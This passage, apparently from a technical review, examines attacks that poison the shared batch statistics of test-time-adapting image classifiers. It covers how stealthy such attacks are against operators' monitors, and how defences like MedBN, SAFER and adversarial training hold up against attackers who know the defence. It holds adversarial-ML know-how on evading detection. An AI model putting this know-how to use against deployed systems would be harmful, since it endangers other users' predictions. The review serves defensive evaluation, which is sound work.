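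The two losses conflict because marked and ordinary pictures share those statistics. For instance, lowering a channel's mean by 0.4 raises that channel's values by the same amount in both kinds of picture. A selective attack has to find changes that matter mainly for features the mark produces. In the experiments, the gradients of the two losses opposed each other in 99.9% of steps.

Adding the losses lets one gradient cancel much of the other. If the attack gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the stealth gradient is $(-0.8, 0.6)$, their sum is $(0.2, 0.6)$, and the attack loss falls only a fifth as fast as under the attack gradient alone. Nguyen and Nguyen instead start from the attack gradient and allow a correction at most half its length. The attack loss then falls at least half as fast as under the attack gradient alone, provided the step is small and the limit on pixel changes does not interfere.

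The method also limits corrections that point from the attack gradient towards the stealth gradient, and the limit tightens as the two gradients differ more. The settings for the CIFAR datasets can shorten the allowed correction in that direction by a factor of about 4.6. The setting for ImageNet-C shortens it by at most 1%, so this part of the method cannot explain the results on that dataset.

### Success rates and the attacker's share

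Nguyen and Nguyen tested Tent, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO (another entropy-based method) on batches of 200 images. Half of each batch came from the attacker, who could change each colour value by up to 16 levels out of 255. They used 32-layer residual networks on the CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer one on ImageNet-C.

Nguyen and Nguyen compared the attack with Rifat and colleagues' Feature Collapse Attack and the attack of Su and colleagues. They optimised the other two attacks with their own simulated batches, because neither was designed for marked inputs and the original versions rarely worked on them. The table averages the results over both marks and all five TTA methods. Entropy drift is the distance between the distributions of prediction entropy with and without the attack. Augmentation inconsistency is the change in how often the model gives different labels to a picture and an altered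 copy of it. Lower values of both mean a stealthier attack.

| | Attack | Attack success rate (%) | Entropy drift | Augmentation inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Nguyen and Nguyen | 88.2 | 0.23 | 21.14 |
| | Rifat and colleagues, adapted | 55.4 | 0.60 | 28.06 |
| | Su and colleagues, adapted | 34.9 | 0.16 | 18.08 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Nguyen and Nguyen | 82.6 | 0.16 | 15.36 |
| | Rifat and colleagues, adapted | 62.7 | 0.62 | 19.09 |
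| | Su and colleagues, adapted | 54.3 | 0.10 | 14.39 |
| ImageNet-C | Nguyen and Nguyen | 93.6 | 0.24 | 22.29 |
| | Rifat and colleagues, adapted | 85.4 | 0.60 | 31.07 |
| | Su and colleagues, adapted | 37.5 | 0.15 | 17.95 |

The paper's headline success rate of around 90% fairly summarizes the results under these conditions, but the rate depends on the model. With a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10-C, the wave mark worked between 41% and 76% of the time, depending on the TTA method. The success rate also rose with the severity of the corruption. On CIFAR-100-C under Tent, it rose from 55% at the lowest level to 77% at the highest.

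The attacker's share of the batch matters at least as much. The average success rate was about 60% when the share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when it was usually near 10%. The two adapted attacks did much worse in both cases, at 14% or less. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that their attack weakens when the attacker controls very few inputs, but a 38% success rate would still be serious for the person whose picture carries the mark.

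Success also generally increased with the number of marked pictures in the batch. The main experiments marked 5% of inputs. A real attacker might care about only one picture, and the success rate would then probably be lower.

### Getting the mark onto someone else's picture

Nguyen and Nguyen do not test a surrogate trained on similar data, so their results do not apply to a company that keeps its source model private. The attacker also needs predictable timing or a large share of the traffic, as with other attacks within a batch.

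An attacker has to get the mark into the victim's picture before the service receives it. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest a physical patch that a camera photographs, or a marker in content that the attacker provides and another application processes. Both are possible, but in all their experiments they added the marks digitally. A sticker on a road sign would appear at different sizes and angles, and rarely in the corners of the picture. The wave pattern covers every pixel, so an attacker would need to alter the image file. The same is true of a third mark, a slight warping of the picture that is hard to see. Attacks using it succeeded 81% to nearly 100% of the time.

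An attacker who can alter the file could also use the source model for ordinary evasion, which needs no shared batch. The marked attack's one advantage is that the same simple mark works on any picture and looks harmless when tested on a frozen model. The paper doesn't compare them, so it is unclear when an attacker would prefer the marked attack, which is more complicated.

### Whether a careful operator would notice

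The best evidence that the attack is stealthy is how little it changes the distribution of predicted labels. On CIFAR-10-C, the KL divergence of the distribution under attack from the distribution without an attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for the Feature Collapse Attack. With ten equally common classes, moving 5% of predictions, drawn evenly from all ten, to one label would give a divergence of about 0.010, and turning all of one class into another would give 0.139.

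If the operator knew exactly how predictions are usually distributed over the ten classes, a standard chi-squared test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still detect a divergence of 0.006 about 80% of the time from roughly 1,300 predictions, or seven batches. In practice the operator doesn't know this distribution so precisely, because the mix of pictures changes during the day. This variation would hide the attack more than the small size of the divergence would.

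The other two measures give weaker support. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave mark, an attack that used only the attack loss had an entropy drift of 0.245 and an augmentation inconsistency of 20.12. The full method had almost the same scores, 0.225 and 20.19, though its label distribution was closer to normal. Adding the two losses with equal weight reduced the scores to 0.078 and 5.81, but the success rate fell to 38%. By these two measures, the full method remained effective largely because it was much less stealthy than the equally weighted version.

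It is also unclear whether an inconsistency of about 20 is small. If the figure is in percentage points, as its size suggests, an operator who ran the same check might well notice the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen do not report how much either measure varies between ordinary runs, set an alarm threshold, or count false alarms. Their results show that the attack changes some statistics less than the Feature Collapse Attack does, but they do not show that it would escape a working monitor.

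Both measures also cover only other users' unmarked pictures. An operator doesn't know which pictures are malicious, so they would monitor the whole batch, including the attacker's half. The malicious pictures had lower entropy than benign ones, so the operator would see an unusually large number of confident predictions. Tent also makes predictions more confident, which could hide some of the increase, but the paper does not test this.

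Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that they did not test monitors that look for changes over time or for unusual internal features. Monitoring the batch statistics seems especially promising because the attack works through them, although benign corruption changes them too. Nguyen and Nguyen also did not test STRIP, a run-time check from the backdoor literature. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes STRIP as using the entropy of predictions to identify poisoned inputs.

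A frozen copy of the model could help if the operator counted its disagreements with the adapted model by label. Suppose the two disagree on 50 of 200 pictures, spread evenly over ten labels. Ten redirected pictures would raise the chosen label's count from about five to about fifteen, which would stand out. But real disagreements are probably less evenly spread, and a single marked picture would raise the count by only one. Monitoring average error would work no better. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm tolerates a rise of five percentage points by default, and the error rate would rise by no more than that even if 5% of inputs carried the mark and the model misclassified all of them.

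## Defences and how well they hold

Operators who give each customer separate batches and a separate model state need no other protection between customers. Those who pool inputs have to make the shared model harder to disturb, and they need different defences for the batch mean and the gradient step. Filtering harmful images out of the gradient step still leaves them in the batch mean, and a more robust mean does not stop the model from learning a wrong association.

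### Source models trained on altered pictures

Malicious pictures can disturb a model only if their pixels change its internal features or predictions. Adversarial training makes the source model less sensitive to such changes. For each training picture, the developer searches for a small alteration $\delta$ that raises the loss, then trains on the altered picture with its correct label:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

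This could weaken both routes, and Wu and colleagues proposed it as a defence against their own attack. But the search covers only changes of up to $\epsilon$ in each colour value, whereas the malicious pictures in their main experiments could have any valid colour values.

Cong and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They report that it blocked the damage but reduced accuracy, and they conclude that none of their defences was effective. These statements are consistent if an effective defence must also preserve the accuracy gained by adapting. A defence that lowers accuracy by more than ten points is of little use to an operator who adapts to gain ten.

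*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) gives an idea of how much adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered data. The experiments used PACS, a collection of art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, with models trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four tests, an ordinary frozen model classified 80.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, and an adversarially trained one 58.1%. When an attacker had altered every picture, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 37.6%, while the adversarially trained model's was 57.8%. By interpolation, the adversarially trained model is the better choice only if the attacker alters more than about 52% of the stream. These attacks target the altered pictures themselves, so the results are better evidence of the accuracy lost through adversarial training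 than of how well it protects other users.

### Mixing old and new statistics

Another of Wu and colleagues' defences blends the statistics stored during training, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, with those of the current batch, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$:

$$\bar\mu=w\,\mu_s+(1-w)\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\sigma_t^2$$

A larger $w$ gives more weight to the training data. At $w=1$ the layer behaves as in a frozen model, and at $w=0$ it recomputes its statistics entirely from the batch. An attacker who moves the batch mean by 0.4 moves the blended mean by only $0.4(1-w)$, but the layer also leaves a share $w$ of any genuine shift uncorrected. In the earlier fog example, the training mean was 10 and the foggy batch's mean was 4. With $w=0.6$, the layer would subtract 7.6, and the foggy values would still average 3.6 below zero before rescaling.

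The defence makes the last normalisation layers use only stored statistics. Wu and colleagues saw malicious images shift the statistics most in these layers. Fixing the statistics prevents that shift, but the features of benign images may already have changed in earlier layers, and the fixed layers can no longer correct for fog or noise.

A running average of the batch statistics reduces the immediate effect of a malicious batch and spreads it over time. *MedBN* tests a running average that starts from the training statistics and gives a weight of 0.8 to the previous value and 0.2 to the new batch. A malicious batch that would have moved the mean by 0.4 then moves it by 0.08, of which 0.064 remains in the next batch and 0.051 in the one after. An attacker who pushes the same way in every batch eventually moves the mean by almost the full 0.4.

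### Replacing the mean with the median

MedBN, presented at CVPR 2024, replaces the batch mean in each channel with the median. It needs no retraining and works with any TTA method that takes its statistics from the batch.

In the earlier batch of 200, ten malicious values of 8 moved the mean to 0.4. MedBN uses the median, which it takes as the 101st smallest value. Since the malicious values all lie in the upper half, this is also the 101st smallest of the 190 benign values. About 53% of the benign values lie below it, so for a normal distribution the median is about 0.07. Raising the malicious values from 8 to 80 would move the mean to 4 but would not change the median.

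*MedBN* proves more generally that a single malicious value can move a mean by any amount, while the median stays between the smallest and largest benign values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. The guarantee ends once half are malicious, and even below that the median can move far within the benign range. If 80 of the 200 values were malicious and all very high, the median would be the 101st smallest of the 120 benign values, or about 0.98, which is nearly a full standard deviation too high.

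The theorem also covers only the centre. MedBN measures spread as the average squared distance from the median $\eta$:

$$\rho^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (z_j-\eta)^2=\sigma^2+(\mu-\eta)^2$$

This is an ordinary average, so one extreme value can still make it as large as the attacker likes. It can never be smaller than the variance it replaces, and in the example it is 4.10, compared with 3.99. The table shows what happens to two benign values, assuming for the blended version that the benign pictures have not shifted from the training data.

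| | Centre | Spread | 0.2 becomes | 1.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Batch mean and variance | 0.40 | 2.00 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Blended, $w=0.6$ | 0.16 | 1.48 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| MedBN | 0.07 | 2.02 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

MedBN keeps the smaller value positive, so it passes through the network's nonlinearity, but still shrinks both values by more than half. If the malicious values were 80, the spread would be 17.9 and the benign value of 1.0 would become 0.05. An attacker who can produce such extreme features could shrink a channel's benign values to almost zero without moving its median.

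The spread could also be measured with a median. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the centre, and in the example it would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72. *MedBN* tested this version and rejected it. Using the MAD cut the success rate of targeted attacks to under 3% on all three benchmarks, but it raised the error rate on ImageNet-C without an attack from 66.62% to 85.08%, which is higher than frozen models usually have there.

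### Results against a well-informed attacker

*MedBN* compares these defences under one attack, a version of Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack with 100 steps instead of 500. Each batch has 200 images, of which 40 are malicious on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet-C. The attacker knows the model's current parameters, the other images and their labels, and the defence. All images have the highest level of corruption.

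The table gives, as percentages, the attack success rate against a chosen victim and, after the slash, the benign error rate when the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | 83.91 / 31.02 | 91.78 / 59.80 | 97.78 / 81.46 |
| Blended, last layers fixed | 33.91 / 27.96 | 16.62 / 55.43 | 32.18 / 77.28 |
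| Running average | 18.18 / 21.65 | 8.71 / 46.89 | 11.02 / 73.21 |
| MedBN | 19.16 / 22.34 | 2.80 / 48.55 | 0.36 / 69.74 |
| Running average with MedBN | 8.67 / 17.77 | 1.60 / 43.35 | 0.27 / 70.22 |

Each defence made it much harder for an attacker to give a victim a chosen label. Without an attack, MedBN raised the error rate only slightly, by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, the general attack raised MedBN's error rate by only 0.2 points, to 69.74%.

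MedBN was weakest on CIFAR-10-C, where the attack still succeeded 19% of the time. The model's ordinary mistakes alone would give a victim the attacker's label about 1.7% of the time, if they were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. The attack's success rate was 7% with ten malicious pictures in the batch and 38% with 80. With the malicious share held at about 20%, the rate also rose as batches got smaller, from 19% with batches of 200 to 29% with batches of 16.

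The blended statistics did much less against general degradation, and sometimes made it worse. On CIFAR-10-C with the 26-layer residual network, the blended version had a higher error rate under attack than plain recomputation on all three kinds of noise and on low contrast (36.23% compared with 30.97%). With a 28-layer wide residual network, its average error rate was also higher, at 42.95% compared with 37.30%. The likely reason is that blending leaves part of the genuine shift uncorrected, which matters most when the corruption is severe. An operator using it would therefore lose accuracy in the conditions where adaptation is most useful.

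The running average's better figures come from an attack on a single batch after a series of benign ones. When the attacker instead tried to cause errors in every batch, the running average's benign error rate on CIFAR-10-C rose by 7.1 points to 28.79%. Some of that increase has another cause, because the rate also rose by 4.3 points with plain recomputation, which carries nothing from one batch to the next. It rose by 4.1 points with the blended version. The extra three points for the running average are what one would expect if the shifts accumulate.

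A running average may also explain why two papers disagree about SoTTA. *MedBN* found SoTTA fairly resistant, with an attack success rate of 21% on CIFAR-10-C compared with 84% for plain recomputation, and attributed this to SoTTA's averaged statistics. Rifat and colleagues found SoTTA no more resistant than the other methods they attacked. Their version may have taken its statistics from the current batch alone, but the two papers also used different attacks and networks.

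### Limiting what the parameters learn

Su and colleagues tested four ways of protecting parameter updates against their own attacks on CIFAR-10-C, with half of the stream malicious. They started from plain entropy minimisation and added components.

An entropy threshold of $0.05\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, excludes uncertain pictures from the update. With ten classes the threshold is 0.115, so a picture is used only if the model gives its top class a probability of about 98% or more. The other three components work much as they do in CoTTA. Augmentation may disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen pixels, parameter averaging gives the old parameters a weight of 0.999, and random restoration resets each parameter to its source value with a probability of 1% at every step. After 69 steps, about half the parameters have been reset at least once, and constant pressure in one direction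 can build up to roughly 100 steps' worth of change.

The table gives benign error rates in per cent for the two attacks.

| | Confident errors | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.81 | 43.81 |
| Entropy minimisation | 54.07 | 73.86 |
| With threshold | 46.24 | 35.86 |
| With threshold and augmentation | 24.01 | 20.05 |
| With threshold, augmentation and averaging | 20.22 | 19.76 |
| With random restoration only | 29.68 | 50.68 |
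| With all four | 20.41 | 20.30 |

With three components, the attacked model did about as well as Tent does without an attack (19.72%). The threshold alone brought error under the high-entropy attack below the frozen model's error rate, but error under the confident-error attack stayed above that rate.

Su and colleagues' experiment provides much stronger evidence for augmentation than for averaging, though they call both very effective. Averaging was added last, when little damage remained, and lowered the error rate by 3.8 points against one attack and 0.3 against the other. CoTTA's good results on the CIFAR benchmarks are indirect evidence for averaging, though CoTTA also uses augmentation and restoration. Random restoration helped a lot by itself but not at all when combined with the other defences. Su and colleagues give no error rates for these combinations without an attack, so their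 effect on ordinary accuracy is unknown.

Confidence filters offer little protection against an attacker who shares a batch with the victim. *MedBN* tested the filters used by ETA and SoTTA against the Distribution Invading Attack. Malicious pictures made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. The filters remove pictures the model is uncertain about, but it was confident about most of the malicious ones. The malicious pictures also produced small gradients, which undermines SAR because it guards against large, noisy ones.

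Nguyen and Nguyen's marked-input attack leads to the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded 88.2% of the time on average against five TTA methods, including EATA and SAR, which both select their inputs. Even if it always succeeded against the other three, its average success rate against EATA and SAR must have been at least about 70%. The same calculation gives about 84% on ImageNet-C. Half of each batch in these experiments came from the attacker, so MedBN's theorem would not apply either.

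### Cleaning the pictures

An operator can also try to remove an attacker's alterations before the picture reaches the model. Compression and similar cleaning did not protect TTT from Cong and colleagues' attack, but JPEG compression worked much better in Koziak and Guo's tests of Tent on PACS. When an attacker had altered every picture, it raised accuracy from 27.8% to 75.8%, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than one percentage point.

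The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Cong and colleagues' attacker could change each colour value by 32 levels out of 255, four times as much as Koziak and Guo's, and larger changes are harder to smooth away. The PACS pictures were also larger, at 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32. Above all, Cong and colleagues measured the damage to other people's pictures after the model had learned from malicious ones, while Koziak and Guo measured accuracy over the whole stream, including the attacked pictures.

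Koziak and Guo's own defence, SAFER, combines several cleaned copies. For each picture it keeps the original and makes four altered versions. Each version goes through up to three random operations, such as rotation, added noise or a change of contrast, and at least one of them must be a blur or a filter that removes fine detail. The model processes all five views. SAFER then scores each view $v$ by how well its features agree with those of the others:

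$$r_v=\frac1N\sum_{u\ne v}\left[\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\tilde z^{(v)}_{b,k}\,\tilde z^{(u)}_{b,k}\right)\right]$$

$N=4$ is the number of altered versions, $B$ is the batch size, $d$ is the number of features, and $\tilde z$ is a feature rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. The expression in square brackets is the average correlation between two views. SAFER sets negative scores to zero, discards the view with the lowest score and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. If the original scored 0.1 and the altered versions 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, SAFER would drop the original and give the others weights of 21%, 25%, 25% and 29%. SAFER outputs the weighted average of the remaining views' predictions, and Tent or another method uses that average to adapt the model.

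The reasoning is that blurring weakens the attacker's alterations in every copy, so the original stands out from the copies. The table shows average accuracy on PACS, in per cent, by the share of pictures the attacker altered. The attacker prepared the altered pictures using a surrogate model trained on similar labelled data, without access to the deployed model.

| | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
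| Tent | 85.35 | 53.08 | 27.83 |
| Tent with blur | 85.05 | 58.52 | 37.60 |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.59 | 80.12 | 75.82 |
| Tent with five views, equal weights | 84.34 | 80.39 | 76.78 |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.55 | 80.75 | 79.83 |

SAFER did best under attack, but compression alone came within one percentage point of it when half the pictures were malicious and within four when all were. Using five views takes about five times as much computation as using one. Koziak and Guo found that two altered versions, at about three times the computation, already gave the largest gains. Replacing the attack with AutoAttack made almost no difference to SAFER's accuracy on the art paintings (73.1% and 73.3%), which stayed above 65% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 levels.

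The paper describes the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures as typically one to two points on PACS and VLCS, another collection of photographs. With Tent, the loss was larger in several cases: 3.7 points on art paintings and about five on two of the four VLCS sources. The loss also reached about five points on OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in several styles. A variant called SAFER-A gives the original more weight when the views agree. On art paintings, it recovered 2.5 of the lost points but was much less accurate when every picture was malicious, at 48.4% compared with 71.7%.

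How much SAFER protects other users is uncertain because these figures mix attacked and benign pictures, but they allow a rough estimate. If Tent had done as well on each half of a mixed stream as on a stream of only that kind, its accuracy would have been 56.6%, the average of 85.35% and 27.83%. It was 3.5 points lower. For frozen models, where pictures cannot influence one another, the same calculation is accurate to within about 0.6 points in each style. So the attacked and benign pictures probably did affect each other under Tent, but most of the measured damage was to the attacked pictures' own predictions. With SAFER the shortfall was 1.4 points, which suggests some protection for other users.

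SAFER also keeps Tent's batch statistics, and it adds a new dependence between users by computing one set of weights for the whole batch. A malicious picture can therefore change how much each view counts in the prediction for another user's picture. No experiment tested an attack through those weights.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was unsuitable. Koziak and Guo note that a meaningful test has to tailor the attack to the defence, and cite Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses*, along with two earlier papers on defences in general. Random transformations are a typical case. An attacker who optimises a picture for one blur may fail against another, but can instead optimise for the average:

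$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(T_k(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

where each $T_k$ is a fresh random draw of the defence's transformations. The attacker uses new draws at every step, so the final alteration works against most of them. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

Koziak and Guo ran such an attack on SAFER, using art paintings with every picture malicious. SAFER's accuracy fell to 13–18% with one draw per step, 6–9% with four and 6–7% with eight. Tent without SAFER scored 1–2%. SAFER's fall should be measured from its accuracy under the ordinary surrogate attack, which the paper's tables put at 72–73%. The paper instead measures it from 80–84%, which matches accuracy on unaltered pictures, but the fall is very large from either starting point. SAFER-A and a version with equal weights fell just as far, so careful weighting of the views gave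 no extra protection.

Averaging over transformations may not be the main cause of the fall, since most of it occurred with a single draw per step, when there was nothing to average. This attacker also targeted the deployed predictor directly, while the earlier one had only a surrogate. An attack on the deployed model by someone unaware of SAFER would have separated the two causes, but the paper reports none. The result does show that SAFER can't be relied on against an attacker who has the current parameters. An outsider who knew about SAFER but had only a surrogate might do better than the original attack, though nobody has measured by how much.

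*MedBN* includes an attack meant to exploit the median, which adds a penalty on the difference between the malicious pictures' median and the benign pictures' median. Against Tent with MedBN on CIFAR-10-C, this attack succeeded 7.47% of the time, compared with 18.36% for the ordinary attack. The lower rate is weak evidence that MedBN is robust, because the penalty discourages moving the median and an attacker would use the ordinary attack instead. A more natural choice would be an attack that left the median alone and inflated the spread, which the theorem does not protect.

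The ordinary attack is the better test, since it already computes its gradients through MedBN's own statistics. But those gradients may be misleading. A small change to a malicious value does not change the median unless that value is the median. Otherwise, the attacker has to push values from one side of the median to the other to move it, and the gradient does not indicate that this would help. A search with a smoothed version of the median might find stronger attacks, so the 19% success rate on CIFAR-10-C could underestimate what an informed attacker can do.

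The components that Su and colleagues tested have had even less scrutiny. Their confident-error attack is designed to get around entropy thresholds, but neither of their attacks is designed to counter augmentation or averaging. An attacker could optimise over the augmentations, as in the attack on SAFER, or cause small errors in a consistent direction that would gradually build up in the average. No one has yet tried either approach, so the error rates of about 20% apply only to attackers who have not adjusted to the defence.

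### The defences side by side

The rows below come from different models, datasets and attacks, so they do not show which defence is best. Figures in brackets are for the same attack without the defence.

| Defence | Route covered | Attacker tested | Residual harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained source model (Koziak and Guo) | potentially both; tested only on a frozen model | surrogate only; every picture malicious | 57.8% accuracy on PACS (37.6%) | 22 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures |
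| Blended statistics, last layers fixed (*MedBN*) | batch statistics | full knowledge; 20% of batch | 34% attack success on CIFAR-10-C (84%) | leaves part of the genuine shift uncorrected |
| Running average of statistics (*MedBN*) | batch statistics | full knowledge; 20% of batch | 18% attack success on CIFAR-10-C (84%) | malicious shifts last beyond the batch |
| MedBN (*MedBN*) | batch statistics; spread unprotected | full knowledge, including the defence; 20% of batch | 19% attack success on CIFAR-10-C (84%) | 0.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy |
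| Entropy threshold (Su and colleagues) | parameter updates | source model and returned probabilities; half of stream | 46% benign error with confident errors (54%), 36% with high entropy (74%) | not reported |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaging (Su and colleagues) | parameter updates | as above; attack not adjusted to augmentation or averaging | 20% benign error with either attack (54% and 74%) | accuracy cost not reported; extra computation |
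| Random restoration (Su and colleagues) | parameter updates | as above | 30% benign error with confident errors (54%), 51% with high entropy (74%) | not reported |
| SAFER (Koziak and Guo) | mainly the malicious pictures' own predictions | surrogate only; every picture malicious | 80% accuracy on PACS (28%) | about five times the computation; up to five or six points of accuracy with Tent |
| SAFER, attacker aware of it (Koziak and Guo) | as above | deployed predictor and its transformations | 6–7% accuracy on art paintings (1–2%) | as above |
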